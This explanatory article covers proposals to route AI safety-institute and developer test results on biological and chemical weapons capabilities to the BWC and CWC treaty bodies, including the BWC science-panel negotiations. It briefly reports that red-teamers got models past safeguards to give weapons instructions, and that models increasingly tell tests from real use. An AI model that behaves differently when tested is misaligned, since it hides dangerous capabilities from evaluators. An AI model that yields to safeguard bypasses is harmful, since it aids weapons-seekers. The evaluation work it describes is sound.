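# Proposals to connect AI safety institutes and developer evaluations with weapons treaty bodies

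## The institutes that test AI models and the bodies that serve the weapons treaties

Two treaties ban biological and chemical weapons in nearly every country. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has been in force since 1975 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) since 1997, and each has a secretariat that serves its member states. Since 2023, public AI safety institutes have examined whether AI models, such as those that run chatbots, could help someone make these weapons. AI companies also test for this, usually before they release a model. The results matter to anyone trying to uphold the two bans, but neither secretariat routinely receives them. Proposals to change this range from creating a scientific panel for the BWC to legally requiring companies to report their tests.

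### AI safety institutes and their access to models

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. Britain founded the first in November 2023 and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no regulatory powers. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), it had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, some of them from the intelligence agencies. The government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, justified doing this work inside the state by arguing that tests that touch on national security require very sensitive knowledge, which only governments have. Even a company with good chemists will not normally know what an intelligence service knows about who is trying to build a weapon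 and where they get stuck.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. It therefore relies on developers to share their models voluntarily. Voluntary access can be extensive. AISI says that two of the leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have given its testers non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

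That access was interrupted in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic launched a restricted model, Claude Mythos 5.1, on September 1 without first submitting it to AISI, although similar American organisations had received it. ITPro reported this in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, and called it the first such omission for an Anthropic model. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the interruption lasted 17 days. The administration then dropped its request, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A British law could make access more secure, but in December the business secretary, Jonathan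 Reynolds, rejected calls for one. He argued, in Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it made rules alone.

The American institute began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and now appears on its official page as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, with biosecurity and chemical weapons among its stated priorities. In May 2026 it had agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to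 Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements allow tests before and after a model's release.

An institute can test a model without an agreement with the developer if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), because anybody can then download it. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, this way in 2026. NIST also tells the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That instruction does not rule out sharing results with a treaty body, but it would make the centre unlikely to champion any scheme that looked like international oversight.

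The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal authority to supervise general-purpose models under the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, and the Office can demand documents, test a model itself and fine a company that refuses. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. Most of the large Western developers have also signed a voluntary code of practice, which commits them to assess chemical and biological risks, among others, and to send the Office a report on each new model. The Act requires the Office to keep the information it receives confidential, so the weapons treaty bodies in Geneva and The Hague may not learn any of it.

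China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is more loosely organised. Launched in early 2025, it is a network of universities, state-backed laboratories and other research organisations, and it has no evident legal power to require developers to submit models for testing. Its members do test models for weapons risks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, has published evaluations of Chinese and foreign models that include biology and chemistry.

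Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten countries besides Britain that have set up similar organisations. Few of them are home to a frontier AI company, so a handful of governments and the developers have most of the direct knowledge of unreleased models.

### How testers look for weapons-related abilities

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, here whether it could help with biological or chemical weapons. The cheapest kind is a knowledge test. Testers write questions that a specialist could answer, often multiple-choice ones about laboratory methods, and compare the model's score with that of human experts. They can repeat the test on every new model at little cost. They learn a limited amount from it, because people who want a weapon must also know what to ask, recognise a bad reply and carry out difficult practical work. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs &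 Human Uplift Studies*, make the general point that such benchmarks often neglect how people interact with a system and predict real-world effects poorly.

In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and spend hours or days trying to get dangerous help from a model. Some focus on getting around its safeguards, which AISI has done repeatedly. The Star reports that AISI got AI systems to share instructions for making chemical and biological weapons, and that it found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. Such results show that a determined expert can extract the material, but red-teaming has no comparison group, so it doesn't measure how much a less skilled person would gain from it.

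Uplift studies supply one. Uplift means how much better people do a task with an AI model than with a baseline, such as internet access alone. The usual design is a randomised trial:

1. The researchers recruit participants, often with a set level of training, and choose a task.
2. They assign each person by lot to a group that may use the model or to a control group that may not.
3. Both groups attempt the task under the same conditions and time limit.
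4. Graders score the work, and the difference between the groups' average scores is the uplift.

If 30 of 100 people succeed with the model and 20 of 100 succeed without it, the uplift is ten percentage points, or a factor of 1.5, and a summary may give either figure. The result also depends heavily on what the control group could use. If that group has last year's chatbot as well as a search engine, rather than a search engine alone, the measured uplift will probably be smaller, even though the new model is equally capable. An uplift figure is therefore of little use without its baseline. The term "uplift" can also mislead, because some of these studies find that a model makes no difference or even slows people down.

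Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run such studies, and they described many practical problems. Companies update a model or its safety filters partway through a trial. Control participants can open a chatbot on their own phones. One interviewee complained that studies measure how well people use AI today, while the people deciding on a release want to know how well users will do after a few more years of practice. The studies ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. No standard is settled yet, but in November 2026 the American centre opened a first draft of guidance for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the agency's current term for advanced AI.

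Testers cannot responsibly ask volunteers to make a nerve agent, so they use proxy tasks, which are harmless but require similar skills. Examples include growing a harmless microbe instead of a pathogen and planning the synthesis of an ordinary compound. Testers use proxies both in uplift studies and in tests of a model working alone. A high success rate on a proxy is weak evidence of danger if the task leaves out the step at which real weapon-makers usually fail, and only someone who knows which step that is can judge whether the proxy is suitable.

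Testers have another reason to prefer proxies, which is that an honest report of a realistic weapons test may contain many information hazards, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. Examples include the questions that worked, the step at which the model was most useful, and the trick that defeated a safeguard.

A newer problem for all of these methods is that models have become better at telling a test from real use. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

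### Who normally sees the results

The developer sees nearly all the results of its own tests. Outside testers normally tell it what they found, partly so that it can repair its safeguards. An institute's findings also go to other parts of its government. AISI works with Britain's national security agencies, and the American centre coordinates with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. The public gets a summary, typically in the document that a company publishes alongside a new model, and sometimes a research paper.

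Outsiders cannot easily measure how much that leaves out, but the interviews give some idea. Of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, nine were public and four were under review. The researchers did not expect to publish the other three, for commercial or security reasons. Researchers often publish only the headline result, without the details of method another specialist would need to judge it. The sample probably makes the field look more open than it is, because only one of the 16 interviewees worked at an AI company.

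Even a bare conclusion can be useful. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering*, observes that developers publish evaluations on pandemic risks but do not typically say whether the same models could assist a chemical attack. Anthropic has advertised for a policy manager for chemical weapons and explosives, and OpenAI reportedly for a similar specialist, so the work is presumably going on, though Sofi doubts that anyone outside the companies will see it.

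### What the two treaties require

The countries bound by a treaty are called its States Parties. Under the BWC, they agree never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or equipment to deliver them as weapons. They must destroy any they have or convert them to peaceful use, and they may not transfer them to anyone or help another state acquire them. Each must also take measures to prohibit and prevent these activities on its own territory. The treaty also gives States Parties the right to exchange equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes.

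The CWC bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons, and forbids members to help "anyone", including private persons, do what the treaty prohibits. Members must declare and destroy old stockpiles, declare certain industrial plants and chemicals, and accept inspections. They must also make the prohibitions binding on people and companies through their own criminal law. Each member designates a National Authority, an office that deals with the treaty organisation and collects declarations from industry.

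Both bans depend on what a substance is intended for. The CWC would cover a new poison designed with an AI model if somebody meant it as a weapon, even if it was not on the treaty's lists of chemicals. Toxins such as ricin fall under both treaties. The bans therefore need little change to cover weapons made with the help of AI, and the main problem is with the institutions that would have to notice such weapons.

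### The two secretariats compared

The BWC has an Implementation Support Unit (ISU), a small office within the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs in Geneva. The CWC has the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, whose staff form the Technical Secretariat. The two bodies differ in almost every way that matters for AI testing. The staff and budget figures below are rounded and apply to the mid-2020s.

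| | BWC and its ISU | CWC and the OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis of the secretariat | Decisions of review conferences, renewed for a few years at a time | The treaty itself |
| Members | About 190 states | 193 states |
| Staff | Four posts | About 500 |
| Yearly budget | Around 2 million dollars, meetings included | Around 80 million euros |
| Power to inspect | None | Routine inspections of declared sites, and challenge inspections at a member's request |
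| Scientific advice | No standing body; states bring their own experts | A Scientific Advisory Board of 25 specialists |
| Decisions | Consensus in practice | Consensus if possible, otherwise a two-thirds vote |

The ISU prepares meetings, helps states carry out the treaty and circulates their yearly reports on their laboratories and disease outbreaks. It does not check those reports, and many states send none. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the BWC as relying on commitments and voluntary information-sharing, with no formal process for verification. The paper gives the Soviet Union as the case that exposed this weakness, because its secret weapons programme went undetected under the treaty until defectors revealed it.

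The ISU has only four posts and could not do much with a technical file on a new model, even if a company sent one. It would need to judge whether the baseline was fair and the proxy task well chosen, and it has no laboratory or scientific board to ask. The OPCW is far better equipped, since it employs chemists and inspectors and has treaty rules for handling confidential business information. It also issued a report on AI and the CWC in March 2026.

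How these bodies make decisions matters as much as their funding. The BWC's members work by consensus, so one objection can stop a measure, and they have been trying to agree on verification for decades. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a draft protocol for inspections in 2001 partly out of concern for proprietary information. AI developers would raise the same concern about their tests. The OPCW's members, by contrast, can vote. In 2021 they voted 87 to 15 to suspend some of Syria's rights over its use of chemical weapons. Russia voted against the suspension and could have blocked it alone under the BWC's practice.

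The BWC's members are trying again. In 2022 they set up a Working Group to recommend ways of strengthening the treaty, and it is due to report to the review conference in 2027. Its seven subjects include compliance and verification as well as science and technology, where a standing advisory mechanism is under negotiation. After the session of August 2026, five negotiating days remained, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.)

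### Where the connection is missing

Companies and governments run the tests, but the treaties bind only states. On the chemical side, Sofi writes that the OPCW therefore cannot compel a private company to submit its evaluations or disclose what its red-teamers found, and that no developer has to consult the Technical Secretariat before releasing a model. The ISU has even less authority, since it cannot compel states either.

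The CWC's inspection powers are of little use with AI developers. Routine declarations cover chemicals and the plants that handle them, which AI developers do not have. A challenge inspection can in principle reach any place on a member's territory, including a company's offices, but only another member can request one, and only to resolve a doubt about whether the inspected state is complying with the treaty. The United States would not be in breach merely because a US company's chatbot gave users dangerous information about nerve agents.

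Governments could partly connect the institutes with the treaty bodies on their own. Both treaties already oblige them to stop private persons from making these weapons, and a legislature could cite that duty in a law requiring developers to report their tests to a national office. The government would still decide what to pass on to a treaty body. Governments can also volunteer findings already. A British delegation, for example, could present a summary of AISI's work at the next meeting of the BWC's members, limited to what its security agencies and the companies had agreed to release.

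No AI safety institute appears to have a standing agreement with either the ISU or the OPCW. AISI and its American counterpart have signed an agreement to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff, but their governments are close allies with long practice in sharing secrets. A similar agreement would be much harder to reach with the OPCW, whose 193 members include Russia, China and Iran.

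The *International AI Safety Report* comes closest to a regular channel open to many governments. AISI provides part of its secretariat, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues list the organisations as the EU, the OECD and the UN, but not the OPCW. The report synthesises existing research, so delegates can learn about weapons risks from it, but not what an institute found in an unreleased model.

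## An expert panel and roster for the Biological Weapons Convention

The advisory mechanism now under negotiation would be the first standing source of scientific advice for the BWC's members. It would also be the most formal way for AI safety institute staff to advise them, because each government would nominate its own experts. Britain, for instance, could nominate someone from AISI. The idea predates the current concern about AI. A paper for the treaty's Eighth Review Conference in 2016, in line with Russian-sponsored efforts to strengthen the treaty, proposed a Scientific Advisory Committee for 2017 to 2021, but members did not set one up. In 2022 they decided to develop a mechanism and left the design to the Working Group.

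### How the mechanism would work

Richard Guthrie, who reports from BWC meetings for CBW Events (2024), sorts most of the earlier proposals into two models. In a "selected" model, a small panel can quickly study a new issue in depth, as the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board does. In an "open" model, any willing member state can send an expert, which brings in more countries. The BWC Working Group decided to have both. Its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (October 2025) sets out two standing bodies, to which states could add temporary groups for narrower questions.

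| | Review Group | Reporting Committee | Temporary working group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | One expert from each state that wants to send one | 25 experts | Up to 15 experts |
| Who chooses them | Each government | The review conference, from governments' nominees | The group's chair proposes names, and states can object |
| Meetings | Four days a year | Two meetings of three days a year | Depends on the task |
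| Product | A broad review of the year's topics | A report with findings and recommendations | A report on one narrow question |

Under that draft, a topic would become a report in five steps:

1. The review conference, which meets about every five years, chooses broad themes by consensus.
2. The members' annual meeting may assign specific topics within a theme. States and the experts themselves can suggest them.
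3. The Review Group meets within 90 days and writes its review.
4. The Reporting Committee reads the review, studies the same topics and writes its own report.
5. Both documents go to the next annual meeting. The ISU may also post the findings online and send them to national contact points.

Delegates changed some of this in August 2026. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), they agreed that the Review Group would report to states every year and that the review conference would receive a five-year compilation, so the smaller committee's work would reach governments through the larger body. They also agreed a paragraph on the Review Group's topics. The version the chair had read out earlier that week let the group discuss topics approved by states as well as those assigned by the review conference. If the conference sets up the mechanism in late 2027,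 the first report will probably reach governments around the end of 2028.

Under the October draft, members' compulsory contributions would pay for the regular meetings and for committee members' costs of taking part. The draft would also add three full-time posts to the ISU's four, which would help because someone has to find the experts, circulate the papers and keep track of what the experts have asked.

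An AI evaluator could enter this structure in several ways, none of them ideal. Each state has one seat in the Review Group, so a government that sent an evaluator could not also send a microbiologist, and most governments would probably prefer the microbiologist. The October draft calls for the Reporting Committee to include eminent people from research institutions, universities, biological companies, and defence and military organisations, but it does not list AI companies. The mechanism's terms of reference do not mention AI either, although their phrase "scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention" is broad enough to cover it.

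Temporary working groups fit best because they can include experts from outside the standing bodies, and their chair can invite further specialists from industry and academia. But under the October draft, each group needs its own funding, and its creation and then its membership must each pass a silence procedure, in which a proposal goes through unless a state objects before a deadline. One government could therefore block a group on AI evaluations or keep a particular institute's staff out of it.

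The mechanism would be advisory, with no authority over policy and no power to compel an institute or company to share test results. An evaluator on the panel could still explain what an uplift study can and cannot show, or point out that a published figure depends on a weak control group. Even though the panel would meet in private, the evaluator would need permission from their government, and usually from the developer, to share unpublished findings.

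### The Trieste simulation

The two-part design has been rehearsed once on the subject of AI, by the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of about 150 academies of science, engineering and medicine, and the US National Academies. The partnership's *Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body* (2024) describes the procedure. The organisers chose the combination of AI and the life sciences because it was topical and relevant to the treaty, and they kept the initial question broad so that the larger body could narrow it down.

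On 14 November 2023 the organisers held an online meeting to simulate the open body. They repeated the agenda in morning and afternoon sessions so that people in distant time zones could attend. The smaller body met in Trieste, Italy, on 27 and 28 February 2024, with 38 participants from 32 countries and another 20 people invited to observe online. The organisers picked experts mainly for their scientific credentials while balancing regions, gender and career stage. Participants' name tags omitted their countries to remind everyone that they spoke for themselves. The meeting had a chair, vice-chairs, rapporteurs and a stand-in for the ISU. After three briefings and a general discussion, participants split into two groups to consider how AI could help or harm biotechnology, international cooperation and security. A science adviser drafted the report overnight and the participants revised it.

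Their findings appear in the InterAcademy Partnership's *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024). The participants thought that AI tools for designing proteins were immediately relevant to the BWC because someone could use them to design toxins. They also stressed that AI's output is digital, and that turning a design into a weapon still takes a laboratory, equipment and skilled people. They saw uses for AI in checking compliance, tracing the source of an attack and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They suggested a primer for the treaty's members on what AI tools can do, and a standing agenda item on AI for any future advisory body. They endorsed the report informally, and it made no formal recommendations.

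The organisers concluded that the exercise gave "compelling evidence" that a two-part mechanism is feasible and useful, but they acknowledged a few difficulties. They had planned one meeting but needed two to test the design. Some participants needed help with visas. The overnight drafting compressed work that the organisers estimate would take an established scientific board about a month. The topic also required people from outside the usual life-science circles, and the organisers found them through their own networks of academies, which the ISU does not have.

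"Compelling" is too strong, because the organisers were judging their own exercise and had invited everyone who took part. In the real mechanism, governments would nominate the experts, some of those governments would distrust each other, and the experts would have to agree on potentially embarrassing findings and recommendations. The Trieste exercise showed that well-chosen scientists from 32 countries can have a useful discussion of AI in two days and write it up. It left out the arrangements that diplomats in Geneva have since argued about most, such as who appoints the panel and who receives its reports.

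The report also shows how quickly advice on AI goes out of date. In February 2024 the participants said one limitation of biological design tools was that they did not scale up to systems as complex as viruses. According to CBW Events, the Working Group's chair opened the August 2026 session by citing recent reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. A mechanism that produced formal output only every five years would have left the older assessment in place.

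### What the panel would study first

Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity specialist who spoke in an online briefing for delegates, proposes in *Panelists' Recommendations* that states adopt the mechanism and at the same time make the convergence of AI and the life sciences its first broad theme. She argues that AI models change within weeks while diplomatic cycles take years, so states cannot wait another year after setting up the mechanism to decide what it should look at.

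She could also cite the October draft, which lets only a review conference or a special conference choose a broad theme and limits the annual meetings to topics within it. If the 2027 conference chose, say, laboratory safety, a study of AI might have to wait until the next conference, due in 2032. The August 2026 wording on additional topics would reduce that risk if it survives, but states would still have to approve the addition, and any one of them could refuse.

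Her proposal would save time only at the start. A panel that reports once a year will always be behind the latest models, so it would do better on questions that change slowly, such as which steps in making a biological weapon AI can help with and what kind of test would reveal that. A theme as broad as "AI and the life sciences" doesn't guarantee that anyone will look at those questions. Experts could spend a whole year on vaccine design and disease surveillance, which many governments would find more useful and less awkward. A state would probably have to propose capability evaluations as a specific topic to get them onto the agenda.

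Nelson also recommended a practice exercise in which states would use AI to search public information and trade data for signs of a simulated treaty violation, without a physical inspection. She wanted access to computing power to count as assistance under the treaty, and codes of conduct for biologists to extend to AI engineers, many of whom have no training in biosecurity. Geoffrey Otim, another panellist, proposed a common safety framework for AI tools that design biological material, including guidelines for developers and expectations for audits. Audits would be closer to the safety institutes' work than anything Nelson suggested, though Otim did not say who would conduct them.

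Sana Zakaria, the third panellist, was more concerned with how the findings would be used. She asked that the mechanism's assessments of new technologies, including AI design tools, be made available promptly and openly to guide voluntary assistance between states. A country could then ask for help with a weakness in its controls before anyone exploited it. This would matter most to governments with no AI safety institute. Suppose the panel reported that AI tools could now redesign a toxin to evade the usual screening of DNA orders. A health ministry with no AI specialists could check whether its suppliers screened orders at all and ask another state for help.

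The October draft would do part of this. It says that the ISU "may" post the findings online and circulate them, but does not require it to. It also plans a second mechanism, for international cooperation and assistance. That mechanism's steering group would coordinate with the science panel, but only to identify discoveries that open new avenues for cooperation and to promote the benefits of peaceful biology. Zakaria's proposal would add security weaknesses to that exchange. Some of those findings would be information hazards, so full openness will not always be possible.

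### A roster of evaluators and weapons specialists

A panel has fixed members and a yearly calendar, while an expert roster is a list of vetted specialists whom a treaty body can call on when a question requires them. A roster is attractive for AI because a new model can appear a week after a panel meeting.

The UN Secretary-General already has a roster for investigating alleged attacks with chemical or biological weapons. The General Assembly asked for such investigations in 1987 and the Security Council encouraged them the following year. Governments nominate experts and laboratories, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, which also houses the ISU, keeps the list. Any UN member can report an attack. The Secretary-General then decides whether to investigate and assembles a team with the skills the case requires. The team visits the site if it can get in, interviews witnesses, takes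 samples and sends them to designated laboratories. It reports to the Secretary-General, who passes the findings on to the UN's members.

The Secretary-General's team in Syria in 2013 consisted largely of OPCW inspectors and World Health Organization specialists. They found clear evidence that rockets had carried the nerve agent sarin into the suburbs of Damascus. The case is a good precedent for combining people from institutions that do not normally work together. The Secretary-General could also act without consensus among the BWC's members.

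A joint roster for AI could follow the same pattern. Governments would nominate evaluators from their safety institutes, along with virologists, toxicologists and people who have worked on weapons inspections. The ISU would check their qualifications and keep the list. If a developer announced that it could not rule out that its new model would help a novice grow a dangerous virus, several BWC members might ask the ISU what this meant. The ISU might then call on two evaluators and two virologists. The evaluators would judge the baseline and how hard the testers had tried to get good answers from the model, and the virologists would judge the choice of proxy task. Together they would write a short opinion for delegates.

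The comparison with the UN roster has limits. Investigators in Syria could collect soil and blood, but an AI team would have no physical evidence to collect, and without the consent of the developer or its government it could read only the published summary. The ISU would also have to renew the nominations often, because an evaluator who has been away from current models for a year may be of little help, whereas a chemist's knowledge of sarin stays useful for decades. And because few countries have institutes, most of the evaluators would come from a small group of mostly rich states, so other members might well ask why they should trust the evaluators' opinion.

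The October draft does not create a joint roster, although parts of it come close. It asks the ISU to use its existing resources to gather views from a balanced and regionally diverse set of scientific and technical experts, who could become an informal list. At the August 2026 session, delegates discussed a reserve list of up to ten experts who could replace members of the Reporting Committee. The reserve list would help fill vacancies, but it would not help answer a sudden question about AI. The International Science Council's *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) calls for an independent mechanism that can bring in additional expertise as needed.

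The participants in Trieste came closest to the joint idea when they suggested a temporary working group of virologists, microbiologists, biochemists, specialists in AI models and people who work across those fields. Neither they nor the International Science Council singled out AI safety institutes as a source of the AI specialists, and Nelson, Otim and Zakaria do not mention the institutes in their recommendations. A government that wanted institute staff to take part would have to nominate them.

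### The need for consensus

The Working Group has to adopt its report by consensus, and the meaning of that word is also a problem for the proposed panel. Guthrie points out in CBW Events (2025) that academics and diplomats can mean very different things by "consensus". Scientists can consider a question settled by consensus even if a few colleagues disagree. If the panel used the diplomatic meaning, one expert could block a sentence saying that current AI models help novices with a dangerous task. To avoid this, the October draft would have the bodies decide by consensus but record minority views. Whether to include the words "by consensus" at all became one of the hardest questions of 2026.

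In December 2024, the Working Group was close to a result after a year of progress, but a single member state undid that progress on the final evening, according to a commentary reposted on Longterm Wiki. Many delegates had hoped to finish by the end of 2025, the treaty's fiftieth year in force. For the August 2025 session, the chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, prepared a working text on other subjects and dealt with the two mechanisms separately, as CBW Events (2025) reported. CBW Events (2025) estimated that about half of the full draft had been agreed by the close of the December session. The Working Group added a week of talks in February 2026, using time set aside for August, and CBW Events (2026) described the progress there as modest.

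At the start of the August 2026 session, delegations declined to formally confirm some paragraphs they had already accepted in informal talks. Meyer said he was "really disappointed" and sent everyone home early. The session went better once he divided the work among small groups, with Pakistan leading the one on science and technology.

The most important dispute for timely advice on AI was over how often the panel should report. Russia, Cuba and Iran wanted its work to go to the review conference, and Russia argued that the treaty gives that conference the job of considering new science. Several others wanted annual reports. In the automatic transcript of the debate, the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, the British delegate objects that saving up five annual reports for one conference would seriously undermine their value. Panama's delegate notes that nobody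 would wait five years to approve assistance projects. The next day the small group compromised on yearly reports through the Review Group.

That compromise could leave a finding about an AI model waiting months for the Review Group's next meeting. When Iran proposed a similar route for the five-yearly report, Germany pointed out that the Review Group might already have met by the time the Reporting Committee finished its work. Delegates also agreed to let the committee hold informal online meetings, but these wouldn't shorten the wait for the Review Group.

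Delegations also disagreed about who should sit on the panel. Nearly every delegation that spoke wanted guaranteed fair geographical representation, and most of them also wanted guaranteed gender balance. The United States preferred to mention neither and was alone in refusing to join a consensus. Uganda's delegate said it would be shocking for a panel to discuss outbreaks without the countries that have them, according to the United Nations transcript of the closing meeting. That is a fair point, but geographical balance would limit the panel's expertise in AI. The BWC's three regional groups date from the Cold War, and Russia has declared itself a group of one, so many delegations would prefer to use the UN's five regions. An even split would give each region five of the 25 seats. Most seats would then go to countries without a safety institute, and perhaps two or three members would have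 first-hand experience of testing advanced models.

Delegates also disagreed about conflicts of interest. These will be common among AI specialists, because many of the people who understand the most advanced models have worked for the companies that make them or test models under agreements with those companies. Canada, Australia and Germany wanted experts to declare such ties. Russia replied that the nominating government should be responsible and that groundless accusations could be used to block an expert's work. Meyer asked who would be punished if an expert lied. India suggested a voluntary declaration made in good faith, and Britain suggested that the chair of the body concerned could review the membership of anyone who filed a false one. The United States made the most useful point for AI, arguing that a declaration should not disqualify anyone, since the people with relevant ties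 often have the relevant experience. The discussion moved on without settling the question.

Russia withheld agreement to several paragraphs on the mechanism until others accepted a different paragraph that it wanted. Meyer had postponed the argument about consensus, so delegates could approve paragraphs only by leaving the words "by consensus" in brackets. They agreed two more paragraphs on the science mechanism this way at the closing meeting. Guthrie names Russia and Iran as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. Their ministers had met a week earlier and promised to cooperate on the BWC. But the United States was also alone in its position more than once that week, so a deal with Russia and Iran would not have been enough.

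A dispute over either the science panel or the cooperation mechanism can block both, because many developing countries want the mechanism at least as much as the panel and delegates have edited the two texts to mirror each other. The United States objected to letting donors other than states pay into the cooperation fund, and the Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute if the EU could not. NTI reported that controls on the transfer of biological materials and technology remained deeply contested, with some states wanting easier access and others insisting on their right to refuse exports.

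By the end of the session, delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft, formally or informally, but every paragraph is provisional until they adopt the whole report, and the rest includes the hardest questions. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review conference, said he remained optimistic but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie heard individual delegates wonder whether another forum might be better. He suggested the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and has no clause on peaceful cooperation, so its members could discuss scientific advice without having to negotiate an assistance fund.

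The final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish the report. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told delegates by video that AI and other advances were making biology's destructive power more accessible. He urged them to reach consensus that week and to give the new mechanisms enough people and money, according to *AI boosting biological weapons threat* in the Hürriyet Daily News. Even if the Working Group adopts its report, the treaty's members must agree again at the 2027 review conference before any government can nominate an expert.

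## Briefings for Biological Weapons Convention delegates

Unlike the science panel, a briefing doesn't require a decision by the treaty's members. Any organisation can invite an AI evaluator to explain test results to delegates, in person or by video call, and no government can veto the invitation. But delegates don't have to attend or use what they hear.

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva runs a series of online briefings with the ISU. According to UNIDIR's *Technical Briefs series on emerging technologies and the Biological Weapons Convention*, the organisers want to bring scientists and diplomats together and turn technical trends into policy options. They also want to support the Friends of the Chair on science, the diplomats who have led the Working Group's discussions of that subject.

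Negotiators were already familiar with webinar briefings. In April 2024 the Friends of the Chair, UNIDIR and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs held a webinar on the proposed advisory mechanism. The InterAcademy Partnership (2024) advertised it as an expert panel followed by questions. The Working Group's chair, Frederico Meyer, explained his working text in a UNIDIR webinar the week before the August 2025 session, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025).

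Two of the technical briefs dealt with AI. Each lasted 90 minutes over the Geneva lunch break, and Clarissa Rios Rojas, an ISU official, moderated both.

### November 2025: biological design tools

The session on 26 November 2025, twelve days before the Working Group's December meeting, covered AI tools that design molecules or help engineer organisms. Unlike chatbots, these tools usually learn from biological data, such as protein sequences, and produce designs.

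UNIDIR's *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges* (2025) lists four speakers: Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank; Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe, a research institute; Geoffrey Otim, founder of SynBio Africa; and Yensi Flores Bueso, a researcher at University College Cork. They discussed the tools, made recommendations and took audience questions. The panel's written recommendations come from all the speakers except Flores Bueso.

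Nelson and Zakaria mostly wanted to improve the mechanism that diplomats were already negotiating. Otim proposed something new, a "BWC-aligned" safety framework for AI design tools. In the same document as Nelson's recommendations, he names five things that the framework would harmonise. He doesn't define them, but they probably mean roughly the following:

- **Safety filters** would stop a tool from accepting a dangerous request or returning a dangerous design.
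- **Risk-tiered access** would leave low-risk tools open to everyone and restrict riskier ones to users whom somebody had vetted.
- **Red-zone definitions** would set out which designs or functions no tool should provide.
- **Developer responsibility guidelines** would tell the makers of a tool what to do before and after they release it.
- **Audit expectations** would describe how somebody should check all this.

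The argument for common rules is that a filter that stops one tool from redesigning a toxin achieves little if another tool will still do it. Otim also wanted the framework to include training and fair access, so that scientists in poorer countries could use safeguarded tools. That would help politically, because many developing countries suspect that new security rules will become another reason to deny them technology.

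Tiered access works only while the developer keeps control of the tool, but many biological design tools are free to download, and a competent user can remove a filter from a copy on their own computer. Someone would also have to write the red-zone definitions, and a precise public list of the most dangerous designs would be an information hazard. The BWC's members have spent years on the composition of a 25-person committee, so they are unlikely to agree on such a list soon. A few governments could instead draft a voluntary version with developers, present it to the other members, and have their own AI safety institutes carry out the audits.

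### February 2026: frontier AI

The second session, on 5 February 2026, covered the most advanced general-purpose models. UNIDIR's *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026) lists four speakers: Friederike Grosse-Holz of the EU AI Office's AI Safety Unit; Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI; Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation; and Cecil Abungu, a researcher at the University of Cambridge.

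The organisers asked for concrete problems facing the BWC and practical ways to address them. They wanted to know how risk-based rules, early oversight and international cooperation could reduce the danger from AI without hindering peaceful biology. UNIDIR posted a recording, but there appears to be no published paper of recommendations like the one from November. Delegates who missed the session therefore have no quick way to check what Grosse-Holz or the other three advised, which is a weakness in a briefing for busy diplomats.

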